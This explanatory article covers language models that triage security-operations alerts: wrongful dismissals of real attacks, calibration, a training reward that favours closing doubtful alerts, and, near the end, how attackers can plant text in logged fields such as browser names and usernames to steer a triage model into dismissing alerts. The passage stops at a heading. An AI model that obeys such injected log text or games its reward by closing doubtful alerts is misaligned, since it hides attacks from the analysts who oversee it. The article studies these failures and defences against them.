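# Language models acting on security alerts: wrong dismissals, misdirected responses and human review

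## How does a language model's output come to change security tools?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for signs of attack and handles the resulting warnings. The warnings start as logs, the records that laptops, servers, firewalls and cloud services keep of logins, file changes and network connections. A large company generates far too many logs for people to read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. The SOC therefore collects its logs in a security information and event management system (SIEM), and engineers write detection rules for it, each describing a pattern that might mean an attack. When incoming records match a rule, the SIEM raises an alert. Traditionally,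 a person then read the alert and decided what to do. SOCs now use large language models for part of that reading, and in some SOCs other software carries out the model's decision before anyone has looked at it.

Triage means deciding whether an alert is real, how urgent it is and who should see it. Junior "tier 1" analysts usually do the triage and pass the harder alerts to tier 2 for investigation, while tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for attackers that no detection rule caught (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Atani, *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, 2025). *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reduces the tier 1 decision to closing the alert or escalating it.

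Analysts usually check an alert's indicators against threat intelligence before deciding what to do. Threat intelligence is outside information on attackers, their methods and their infrastructure. An indicator is a value that may be a sign of an attack, such as an internet address, a domain name or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners for the training company SANS Institute, found that 80% use threat intelligence in their operations.

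Other tools carry out the model's decisions. Endpoint detection and response software runs on each machine and can cut it off from the network. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps such as looking up an address, blocking it at the firewall and opening a ticket. Playbooks can close alerts and block addresses without a language model, but the model adds a judgement that no engineer wrote down in advance.

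### Why SOCs want to automate triage

*Advancing Autonomous Incident Response* (Tellache, Korba and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry average of 4,484 alerts a day. In *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey by Prophet Security, which sells AI for security operations centers (SOCs), respondents put the average investigation at roughly 75 minutes. At that rate, investigating every alert would take about 5,600 hours a day, or 700 analysts on eight-hour shifts, though this is only a rough indication of scale because the two figures come from different populations.

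Nearly all of that work would go on harmless events. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, a stream of 4,484 alerts a day would include one from a real attack about every two days. Most of the others are false positives, which are alerts triggered by legitimate activity. When attacks are this rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, a result statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Accuracy is also a poor measure of triage at this rate, because a program that closed every alert would be right 9,999 times in 10,000 and still miss every attack.

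Overloaded analysts already take shortcuts. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules (standing instructions not to raise, or to close automatically, alerts that match a pattern), skimming by severity, and relying too much on the scores that tools assign. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* covers a survey by Dropzone AI, another vendor, in which organisations never investigated or validated 55% of their alerts and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every one. Dropzone AI sells automated investigation, so it has a commercial interest in such figures. Still, when a model wrongly closes an alert, the fair comparison is with a queue where perhaps nobody would have opened that alert, rather than with a careful analyst who has plenty of time.

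### One alert, from login to closure

In a fictional case, an accountant's account signs in at 02:14 from an internet address it has never used before. A detection rule matches any successful login from an address new to the user, so the SIEM raises a medium-severity alert. The alert contains little more than the time, the username, the address and the name of the rule.

The next step is enrichment, in which software adds context to the alert. It looks up the user's job in the staff directory and her laptop in the asset inventory, then collects other recent alerts on the same account. It also submits the address to a service such as VirusTotal, which returns a reputation score and any history of malicious activity.

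Then comes retrieval. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents relevant to a query and placing them in the model's input before it answers. The software converts the alert's text into a vector, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and compares that vector with those of stored passages from threat reports. The common measure is cosine similarity:

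similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The closer the two vectors are in direction, the closer the value is to 1, and the passages with the highest values go into the model's input. The calculation measures only resemblance, so a passage can score highly even if it is false, out of date or about a different attacker. Suppose the top passage lists the address as an exit point of a commercial VPN service, which many legitimate travellers use.

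The model receives the alert, the added context and the passages as one text, with an instruction to answer in a fixed format. It returns a record like this one:

```json
{
  "alert_id": "A-20417",
  "verdict": "false_positive",
  "confidence": 0.94,
  "severity": "low",
  "action": "close",
  "target": null,
  "reason": "Address belongs to a commercial VPN; no other suspicious activity."
}
```

Nothing in the SIEM has changed yet. The action parser is the code that turns the model's answer into a structured change, which is a field value, rule or command that security software applies without interpreting prose.

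- `alert_id` selects the record to change.
- `verdict` and `confidence` decide whether the parser may act. Here it closes only false positives with a confidence of 0.90 or more and sends everything else to an analyst.
- `severity` overwrites the "medium" that the detection rule assigned.
- `action` selects the command. The value "close" makes the parser send the SIEM a request to set the alert's status to closed.
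- `target` names the machine, account or domain that a containment command would act on. Closing an alert needs no target, so the field is empty.
- `reason` goes into the alert's history as a note, and no software acts on it.

The `reason` field holds most of what a person would want to check, but it doesn't affect the outcome. The alert would close even if the reason were nonsense, as long as the other fields stayed the same. If the model had written "disable_account" as the action and the accountant's username as the target, a parser that permitted the command would have locked her out, even if the explanation sounded reasonable. The model generates the confidence value, "0.94", in the same way as the words around it, so an analyst can treat it as a real success rate only if someone has checked that such numbers match outcomes.

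### Four kinds of change

Software can use a language model's answer in four broad ways. It can re-score an alert, which changes the alert's severity or priority after the SIEM has raised it. It can close the alert, which removes it from the list of open work. It can add a rule for future alerts. It can also carry out containment, an action meant to stop an attack, such as isolating a machine, blocking a domain or resetting an account.

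| Change | How long it lasts | How easily someone can undo it | Who would notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring an alert | Until a person or program scores it again | One edit | The analyst who reaches it in the queue; nobody, if the new score is below what the shift has time to read |
| Closing an alert | Indefinitely | One command, once somebody suspects the mistake | Usually nobody, until the attack shows up some other way |
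| Writing a rule | Until somebody removes it or it expires | Deleting it is quick; finding what it hid in the meantime can require a search through old logs | Analysts, if it raises too many alerts; usually nobody, if it suppresses them |
| Containment | Until somebody lifts it | Minutes for a simple block, longer for a rebuilt machine; lost working time does not come back | The person or service that loses access, often at once |

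A wrong block usually produces a complaint. For example, an accountant who cannot log in calls the help desk, which finds the command that disabled her account. She has good reason to pursue the problem even though she knows nothing about triage models. Some wrong blocks go unnoticed, such as a block on a domain that nobody in the company visits.

A wrong dismissal (closing a real attack's alert, or scoring it so low that no analyst will open it) brings no such complaint. The attacker will not report it, and the accountant may be asleep, unaware that anyone has used her password. The SOC has also lost its prompt to look, because the alert has left the queue. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) counts this outcome separately as a lost case, meaning an attack that the detection stage caught but that has no open alert left after triage.

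A missed case can still be discovered. An intruder who later copies files may set off a second rule, and Crowley's respondents also start responses after reports from users (77%) and after finding evidence in proactive hunts (63%). But endpoint alerts (86%) and automated SIEM alerts (78%) are more common triggers, and both go directly to a triage model. Finding the intrusion another way also takes longer, which gives the attacker more time.

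### A system that stops at a written plan

Tellache and colleagues, at the French cloud company Oodrive and the University of La Rochelle, built a system that covers the first part of this path. It extracts addresses, domains, hashes and web links from a SIEM alert and looks them up in VirusTotal. A language model rewrites the alert together with the results, because raw alerts contain too little text for a useful similarity search. The system then retrieves matching passages from a database of public reports on attack campaigns, and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, writes an incident response plan. The plan is prose for a human responder, and the system has no action parser, so a bad plan has no effect unless someone follows it.

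The main test used 100 real alerts, chosen at random from those in the company's SIEM dated 10 August to 8 September 2024. Three other language models then scored each result from 1 to 5 on answer relevance (whether the response addresses the alert), context relevance (whether the retrieved material suits the alert) and groundedness (whether that material supports the response).

Depending on the scoring model, mean answer relevance was between 4.26 and 4.97, and mean groundedness was between 4.19 and 4.53. Context relevance was much lower, between 3.15 and 3.62. Tellache and colleagues attribute this partly to false positives among the alerts, for which VirusTotal did not recognise the indicators or no report described a matching campaign. They write that in such cases the system produced a coherent answer that did not rest on the retrieved context. It did so even though GPT-4o had been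 instructed to give no answer if the context did not support one.

None of the three scores measures whether the decision was right. The right response to a false alarm may be to close the alert and do nothing, yet a detailed plan for stopping an intruder could still score 5 for relevance. Similarly, a plan that closely follows a mistaken report is well grounded but wrong. Scoring correctness would have required verifying whether each of the 100 alerts came from an attack and what the SOC should have done about it.

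The comparison with human judgement relied on one security expert at the company, who rated the plans for only 10 simulated alerts. The mean ratings were 4.20 for answer relevance and 4.10 for each of the other scores. All ten alerts came from attacks that the researchers had staged, so the ratings do not show how the system treats harmless activity. The study is evidence that a model can write a relevant plan from retrieved intelligence, but not that software could safely execute the plan.

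### Elastic's own SOC

Elastic, which sells a SIEM, runs its own products in its internal SOC and has published unusually specific accounts of how they fit together. In that SOC, the model's answer closes alerts. Elastic is describing its own product, so its speed and accuracy figures warrant some skepticism, but the design details are still useful.

The first stage uses no AI. When a detection rule fires, a fixed workflow runs up to 16 database queries that look for known harmless explanations, and it closes the alert if any query finds one. In an example from Elastic that resembles the accountant's login, the query searches the past 24 hours for a sign-on from the same address that Okta, a login service, had rated low-risk. Elastic prefers queries where they suffice because they are fast, cheap and give the same result every time. The published query can still be wrong because it matches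 the address without checking that the user is the same. One employee's ordinary login could close an alert about another's stolen password if both came through the same address.

The workflow enriches the remaining alerts with data from more than 20 sources and sends them to a triage model, which can also draw on Elastic's published research on attackers. The first line of the model's answer must state a verdict (true positive or false positive), an assessment (malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign) and a confidence (high or low). The action parser checks whether the text contains certain strings of characters. If the verdict is false positive and the confidence is high, the workflow attaches a note and closes the alert. It turns every other alert into a case for further investigation.

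The format allows sixteen combinations of the three values, and four of them close the alert, according to Elastic's description. In one of those four, the model has labelled the alert both a false positive and malicious. There is no evidence that this contradiction occurs in practice, but a parser would catch it only if its programmer had written a check for it.

Elastic reports that automatically closing an alert usually takes under a minute, compared with 15 minutes or more for an analyst. For alerts that become cases, specialised models investigate by domain (Windows machines, cloud accounts and so on) and another model writes up the verdict. Jewitt reports in *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* that one Windows investigation costs $0.69. His data cover 36,822 conversations with the models, about 99.3% of them run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At $0.69 per investigation, a SOC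 could afford a first look at every alert, which human analysts don't have enough hours to provide.

A later account from Elastic describes a fuller structured record. One model compares the new alert with past cases from the same detection rule and returns JSON that includes a recommended severity of medium, high or critical. There is no "low" option, so the model cannot use this field to recommend moving an alert to the bottom of the queue. A second model uses that record to investigate and reach a verdict. Elastic reports that the verdicts matched analysts' reasons for closing cases 60% of the time at first and 92% after engineers supplied more context, mainly written guidance for each rule, staff data and the outcomes of the previous 30 days' cases.

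The 92% measures agreement between the model and analysts who read its summary before deciding. A button in their chat application closes the case, marks the AI as correct and fills in the closure notes. Some of the rise may therefore come from analysts accepting a plausible summary. The measure also covers only cases that an analyst closed. Alerts that the first triage model dismissed never became cases, so wrong dismissals would not lower the score.

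Elastic is more cautious about automation in the security product it sells than in its own SOC. Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* explains that in version 9.5 of the product, automatic closing is off until the customer enables it, and then applies only to false positives above a confidence threshold that the customer sets. The product can also draft a new detection rule, which an analyst must approve before it takes effect. Elastic's own SOC is moving towards more autonomy. Musquez, an automation engineer at the company, reports that the SOC has decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own.

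### How common autonomous use is in 2026

Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have made them a defined part of the SOC's work, while the other 43% use them informally. A separate SANS survey, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*, found that 78% of organisations use AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% in 2025. Both surveys' figures include analysts who paste commands into a chatbot as well as SOCs that close alerts automatically.

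Vendors' surveys address autonomy more directly, but their definitions are looser and the vendors have a commercial interest in the results. Prophet Security reports that 40% of its respondents have deployed AI in the SOC and 56% are evaluating or piloting it. In Dropzone AI's survey, 39% use AI for autonomous investigations. An investigation doesn't have to change anything, though, and a Dropzone executive told ITPro that the company's own product works in a read-only mode with no privileges to act. In *Chapter 3* of Darktrace's survey, 67% say they use "agentic AI", for example in autonomous security operations, but Darktrace adds that security professionals are waiting for better explanations of the output before they allow autonomous action.

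None of these percentages measures how many SOCs let a model's answer close alerts or isolate machines without a person's approval. Products with this capability are on sale. Ndichu and colleagues describe SOAR platforms that use a confidence level to choose between automatic closing, escalation and automatic containment. They also conclude, from 87 core studies published between 2015 and 2026, that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. The most detailed record of daily use that they cite shows analysts using a model for more modest tasks. In this preprint, 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, and the largest share, 31%, asked for help with understanding, analysing or writing commands.

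## How often do models dismiss real attacks when no one is deceiving them?

A model can dismiss a real attack without being deceived, because many attacks consist of steps that employees also take for legitimate reasons. Counting these mistakes requires knowing what really caused each alert. A working SOC seldom knows this about the alerts it has closed, so most available figures come from simulated companies or staged attacks.

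### A simulated company with known attacks

The most detailed count of lost cases is in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a November 2026 study by Jérémy Canale. Canale built a simulated company modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The company has 200 employees with 343 devices, and 23 internal services running on 166 machines, which together produce about 415,000 log events a day.

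The simulator inserts 26 types of attack into this activity. In one, an employee uses an emergency privilege when there is no emergency. It also inserts harmless look-alikes, such as an engineer using the same privilege during a real outage. Every event has a correct label, so Canale could check each of the model's verdicts against it.

Rules and statistical baselines mark unusual events, and software adds up the marks for each person, device or service and raises an alert when the total is high enough. The model then receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as the person's role, usual hours and on-call status. It answers "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and states a confidence between 0 and 1. A "benign" answer with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert.

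One attack can raise several alerts, such as one on a stolen account and another on a laptop. If the model closes the first and an analyst reviews the second, the SOC may still find the intruder. The attack becomes a lost case only if none of its alerts stays open.

The main run covered two simulated days, but only the last day and a half counted. In that time, 73 attacks began. The detection stage caught 39 of them and missed the other 34 before any language model was involved. It raised 114 alerts, 49 of them false. Canale gave these alerts to two Google models, the small and cheap Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4. In a further test, Gemini 4 worked as an agent that could look up more events before answering.

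| Triage | False positives left per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

The third column covers only alerts where the model could see at least one event from an attack. Without tools, both models closed about 90% of the false positives, which is the main reason a SOC would buy them. They also dismissed 31% (Gemini 4) and 44% (flash-lite) of the attacks that the detection stage had caught. The agent dismissed fewer attacks, but it left almost three times as many false positives open as Gemini 4 did without tools.

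No answer cited an event that was missing from the input. On real attacks, 56% of the events that flash-lite cited and 68% of those that Gemini 4 cited belonged to the attack. The models often looked at the right events but judged them harmless. When Canale removed background details about staff and devices, flash-lite kept an alert open for 21% of the 73 attacks, down from 30%.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

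Thirty-nine attacks is a small sample, so this run is weak evidence that Gemini 4 is the safer of the two models. A standard 95% confidence interval is 19% to 46% for 12 losses in 39 attacks, and 29% to 59% for 17 losses. Flash-lite performed similarly in a larger test, wrongly closing 45% of 186 attack alerts across three simulated worlds.

The attack rate is far higher than is realistic. The two-day worlds contain about 49 attacks a day for 200 people, and 57% of the alerts in the main run were real, compared with about 0.01% in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite. This difference greatly affects the mix of real and false alerts among those dismissed. It affects the loss rate less, because the model judges each alert separately and doesn't know how many others are real.

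Canale's prompt may also have pushed the model towards "benign". It includes a warning that legitimate activity which looks suspicious is common, with examples such as nightly backups and travel. That is sound advice in most companies, but more than half of Canale's alerts are real. Canale did not test a prompt without the warning. On the other hand, the simulated company logs everything and can link every event to a person or device. Few real companies can, and a model with less information could do worse.

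In all these runs, every alert went to the model. Canale's recommended pipeline, in which fixed software determines beforehand which alerts the model may close, missed fewer attacks.

### An illustrative day

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts in a day and 10 of them come from real attacks, one alert per attack. Suppose also that its model closes 90% of the false alerts and 35% of the real ones. The 35% is within the range that Canale measured.

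| | Real attacks | False positives | Total | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts raised | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Dismissed by the model | 3.5 | 891 | about 895 | 0.39% |
| Left for analysts | 6.5 | 99 | about 105 | 6.2% |

The SOC has lost more than a third of the attacks it had detected, even though 99.6% of the model's dismissals are correct. Someone who re-read 100 randomly chosen dismissed alerts would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding any attacks.

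A "benign" verdict from this model is weak evidence that an alert is harmless. It lowers the chance of an attack from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 256.

At the 0.01% attack rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite, the same model would dismiss one real attack about every four weeks, while correctly dismissing about 26,000 other alerts. A manager who saw no trouble in a month of watching this system would have learned very little about it.

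The model may still be better than what it replaces. If analysts have time for only 105 alerts and pick them at random, they will open about one of the ten real ones. With the model's help, they open six or seven. A good severity ranking would also beat random picking, perhaps by a wide margin, so a SOC would need to compare the model with its current ranking to know whether the model helps.

### When dismissal is worth the risk

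Whether to dismiss an alert depends on three quantities: the probability p that it is a real attack, the cost M of missing that attack, and the cost R of having a person review the alert. Dismissing has an expected cost of p × M. Reviewing costs R, if the reviewer always recognises a real attack. Dismissal is the cheaper choice when

p × M < R, or equivalently p < R / M

If a review takes 75 minutes, the average in Prophet Security's survey, and an analyst costs $60 an hour, R is $75. If a missed attack costs $100,000, the threshold is 0.075%, or one attack in about 1,300 alerts. The dismissed pile in the example averages 0.39%, about five times the threshold. Reviewing all 895 alerts would cost about $67,000 and catch attacks with an expected cost of $350,000. Reviewing them would break even if a missed attack cost about $19,000. All these figures except the 75 minutes are invented, but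 they show that a dismissed pile can be worth reviewing even when 99.6% of its alerts are harmless.

The rule applies to each alert separately. Some of the 895 alerts will have a much lower chance of being real than 0.39%, and the SOC should dismiss those even if a miss is expensive. To do so, it needs an estimate of p for each alert. It also needs enough analysts, and reviewing all 895 alerts would take about 140 of them for an eight-hour shift. When no one is free, each review takes an analyst away from something else they would have examined, which raises R and therefore the threshold. The threshold also rises if analysts recognise only 80% of the attacks they open, because a review then prevents less harm, and dismissal is the better choice when p is below R / (0.8 × M).

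### A training reward that favours closing

Canale's training experiments show how a SOC that trains its own triage model also sets a threshold, even if no one writes it down. He first used supervised training, giving Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, alerts with the correct answers attached. He then applied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model answered each alert eight times, a program scored the answers, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

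Most of the score came from the verdict:

| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If the alert is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (close) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

These numbers look cautious, since closing an attack earns the worst score in the table. But consider an alert that has probability p of being an attack. Closing it earns −1 with probability p and +1 otherwise:

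closing: −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p

Sending it to review earns 0.5 with probability p and nothing otherwise:

review: 0.5p

Closing an alert earns more than sending it to review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, that is, when p is below 0.4. Answering "malicious" earns more than review only when p is above 0.5, so that option doesn't change the result. A model that maximised this reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being a real attack. In the earlier formula, R / M is 0.4, so the reward weights a missed attack only two and a half times as heavily as a review. In the example with a $100,000 miss, the miss cost more than 1,300 times as much as a review.

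To test the model on new kinds of attack, Canale trained versions of it without ten of the 26 attack types. He tested these versions on 83 alerts from four of the omitted types, 170 alerts from types included in training, and 159 false positives.

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unseen attack alerts closed | False positives closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 11% | 36% | 89% |
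| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| Supervised, one pass, then GRPO (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |

All six GRPO runs closed more alerts of every kind than the supervised model they started from, and the increase was largest for unseen attacks. A second pass of ordinary supervised training had the opposite effect and added almost no false positives. Of the 83 unseen alerts, 56 involved a single behaviour, the use of an emergency privilege without an incident, so the results are better evidence about that behaviour than about new attacks in general.

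The reward offers a natural explanation. If an unfamiliar attack looks fairly harmless to the model, its p falls below 0.4 and closing the alert earns a higher expected reward. Canale presents this as a hypothesis, and his caution is justified. The model's stated confidence doesn't reveal p, because the trained versions stated 0.9 on every answer. He also got mixed results when he made the penalty for closing an attack five times larger, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15. Wrongful closures of unseen attacks fell from 57% to 43% with one random seed but rose from 68% to 70% with another.

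Part of the reason may be how GRPO scales scores. From each answer's score, it subtracts the average for its group of eight, then divides by the group's spread. If seven answers send an attack to review and one closes it, the closing answer gets the same scaled score whether the penalty is 1 or 5. The larger penalty has an effect only in groups with at least three different scores.

However, when Canale trained on all 26 attack types, GRPO reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. He suggests that GRPO may move a model towards a particular closing rate, whether the model starts above or below it. But most of the alerts gave GRPO nothing to learn from, because all eight answers to each alert scored the same. Whether or not his explanation is right, a SOC training its own model would benefit from checking how the reward scores closing a doubtful alert, and from testing the model on attack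 types that were not in the training data.

### What the model looks at before it decides

Some wrong dismissals happen because the model decides on too little evidence. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) tested this in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* with one invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". The logs came from a public recording of staged attacks on a test network. One half-hour of web server logs contained scanning, password guessing and a break-in, and another half-hour from the same server contained no attack.

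Four models first judged the attack from the alert and a short statistical summary of the network logs, which gave the number of events, the most frequent detection signatures and the most frequent addresses. Each model judged the attack 100 times, and none of the 400 answers was "malicious". Most were "uncertain", including all of GPT-5-mini's and 99 of Claude 3 Haiku's. Gemma 3 answered "benign" every time, and Qwen3 did so 35 times. Altogether, 34% of the answers would have dismissed the attack.

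They then added a structured search. In the first call, the model chose from a set of prepared database queries, could write one of its own, and picked keywords to look for in the login records. It summarised the results in a second call and gave its verdict in a third, with the option of one more round. With this search, the same four models recognised the attack in 93% of runs on average, ranging from 81% for Gemma 3 to 100% for GPT-5-mini. The models called the attack benign in 7 of 400 runs.

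The improvement only partly carried over to the quiet half-hour. There the models wrongly answered "malicious" only twice in 400 runs, but 43% of the answers were "uncertain", and GPT-5-mini gave that answer in all 100 of its runs. An uncertain answer on a harmless alert is safe, but an analyst still has to read it. Because most alerts are harmless, a SOC using GPT-5-mini in this arrangement might save very little work. The experiment also used only one attack, so a hundred runs on the same logs show how consistent a model is but not how it would handle a different intrusion.

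*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, by Tsegai and colleagues (October 2026), uses a far larger sample of 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to an attack. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded logs from a test network through a working SIEM. The model receives one alert and must decide which searches to run before closing or escalating it.

They tested five common ways of organising a model's work, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The simplest allowed up to three searches and one answer. Others ran several investigations and took a vote, or asked the model to review its own conclusion. The simplest did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst dismissed 70.2%.

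Many wrong dismissals followed searches that found nothing. With a method that chooses each search based on the previous result, GPT-4.1 dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the model searched for the wrong name or hour. None of the five methods checked for such mistakes. Empty searches don't explain all the wrong dismissals, because 391 of the 602 came after at least one search had returned a record.

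GPT-4.1 introduced more errors than it corrected when it reviewed its own answers. It corrected 16 and introduced 79 in one method, and corrected 25 and introduced 132 in another. Most of the changes in the first method came without new evidence, so the model was reinterpreting the same records. There was still room for improvement, because 199 of the 225 attack alerts were caught by at least one of the five methods.

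Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system, AIDA, that missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. One role gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides. AIDA records a search that finds nothing as a gap in the evidence. It closes an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert is harmless or its search was sufficiently complete. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

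The gain in attacks caught seems to come from how the first role gathers and records evidence, while the challenge and judgement mainly remove false alarms. The deciding role overturned 31 proposals, and each time it closed a harmless alert that the first role had wanted to escalate. It never reversed a proposal to dismiss a real attack. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first role working alone caught as many attacks as the full system.

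The 3.1% miss rate also depends on the attacks tested and the model used. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of automated scanning of a web server, an early and noisy stage of an attack. AIDA missed all three alerts for another kind of scan and one of the two for an intruder gaining higher privileges, though these are too few alerts to show much. On a second recording with more varied attacks, it caught 95% of only about 20 attack alerts. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the same system missed 91% of attack alerts in the smaller test, while the similarly sized Qwen3.5 9B missed 7%. A SOC that swaps the model inside a working triage system therefore has to measure its miss rate again.

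### Scoring alerts instead of closing them

A SOC might try to avoid wrong dismissals by leaving every alert open and having the model only set priorities. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Ai2 sort 178 manually labelled alerts into true and false positives and rate each one low, medium, high or critical.

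Several models had strong recall on the first task, meaning they recognised a large share of the real positives. Rating severity was much harder. Some models caught most of the high-severity alerts, but their precision was consistently low because they also rated many less serious alerts as severe. Overrating alerts is the opposite of wrongly dismissing them, but it can have the same result. If too many alerts are rated "high", analysts can't use the rating to decide what to read first, and a real attack may wait in the queue until the shift is over.

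Rieger and colleagues also tried older and much cheaper methods on the first task. A linear support vector machine, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature of an alert, balanced precision and recall better than anything else they tested, including all eight language models. Unlike the language models, it needs labelled alerts from the organisation. Where a SOC has kept such records, the result suggests trying the simple classifier first. The test used only 178 alerts, so the order of the top few methods could easily change on another sample.

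### Genuine threat intelligence can mislead too

Passages that a model retrieves about attackers can cause errors even if every sentence in them is true. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, on 350 genuine reports about hacking campaigns. For each report, the model had to identify the group responsible, the start of the campaign, the software vulnerabilities the group exploited and its method of entry. The correct answers came from an existing dataset that people had checked by hand.

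The models found 87% to 90% of the vulnerabilities, but only 67% to 72% of those they listed were correct. Between 53% and 68% of their answers about the method of entry were correct. Earlier studies reported precision of 83% or more, but they tested single sentences or short paragraphs, while these reports averaged 3,009 words.

The models probably struggle with more than the length of the reports. A report on one campaign often mentions other groups that used the same technique, or methods that the same group used years earlier. The models often listed these details as part of the campaign, while a reader who knows the report's purpose would treat them as background. One report on a group known as APT37 identifies emailed links as the way in, but another passage, read out of context, suggests that the way in is unknown.

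Mezzi and colleagues did not test alert triage, so their error rates cannot be converted into rates of wrong dismissal. Such errors could still lead to a wrong dismissal if a model links a campaign to the wrong vulnerability, finds that the company's servers do not have that vulnerability, and concludes that an alert is harmless. Relying on the model's memory would be worse, because models given only a group's name and description recalled at most 17% of the vulnerabilities it had exploited.

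Giving the models worked examples or further training on the task had mixed results. Further training greatly improved Gemini's answers on the method of entry but made all three models worse at naming the group. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well read long reports better. A SOC can check this with a few dozen reports its analysts already know.

### Does the model know when it is likely to be wrong?

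The dismissal rule requires a probability. The confidence value in the model's answer could serve as one if it were calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts given with a confidence of 0.9 are right.

Canale measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what actually happened (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25. Gemini 4 scored 0.18 and flash-lite scored 0.25, so by this measure flash-lite's stated confidence was no more useful than writing 0.5 on every alert.

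The models that Canale trained himself were worse because they wrote 0.9 every time, having learned from training answers that all contained that value. The 0.90 check in the accountant's case would pass every "benign" verdict from these models.

In one example from Tsegai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 proposed that seven successful logins to one mail account in three minutes were an attack, and gave a confidence of 0.95. The logins were harmless, and the pattern fitted a mail program reconnecting. This error was a false alarm rather than a dismissed attack, but a reader could not have told from the confidence score that the verdict was wrong.

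Models also assign a probability to each word or word fragment they write, and some providers make these values available. Canale proposes using the probability a model assigns to its verdict, after adjusting it against alerts with known answers, but he did not test the idea.

Mezzi and colleagues tested unadjusted probabilities of this kind, but only for GPT-4o extracting facts from reports. They grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its actual accuracy. The average gap was 28 percentage points for vulnerabilities and 16 for the name of the group. Adding worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4o's vulnerability lists more accurate but widened their gap to 35 points. Canale's proposal therefore depends on the adjustment against known answers, which has to be repeated whenever the model or the prompt changes.

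## Can text written by an attacker in the logs make a model dismiss an alert?

It can in tests, but the success rate depends heavily on the model, the task and the wording. Researchers call it prompt injection when an outsider places text in a model's input to steer its answer.

An attacker can put a prompt injection in the logs by sending it to the software under attack, which records what the attacker sends. Misleading an assistant that reads web pages is less direct, because someone has to publish a page and hope that the assistant fetches it. A web server logs the page each visitor asks for and the name of the visitor's browser, and the visitor's own computer supplies both. The record of a failed login includes whatever username the person typed. In the accountant's case, the intruder had to use her real username but could have chosen the browser name that went into the login record.

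Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a single request can carry both an attack and a message to the model that later reads the logs. The attacker doesn't need an account, access to the internal network or knowledge of the SOC's prompt. They only need to guess that a model will read the logs.

Suspicious text in the logs is evidence of the attack, so the SOC can't solve the problem by deleting it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a design for investigating intruders who touch decoy cloud resources, proposes shortening the fields that outsiders can write, neutralising special characters in them and marking them as data. It also proposes testing whether the attacker's text still appears word for word in the final report, because hiding it from the analyst would also be a failure. The prototype does not yet include these measures.

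Some attacker-written text may never reach the model, because a SIEM can cut or rewrite fields as it stores them. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, Seymour catalogued the attacker-written fields that survive in a real company's SIEM and tested whether text in them steers the AI agents built on it. Most other experiments give the logs directly to a model without passing them through a SIEM.

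### Orders mostly fail, but false authority works

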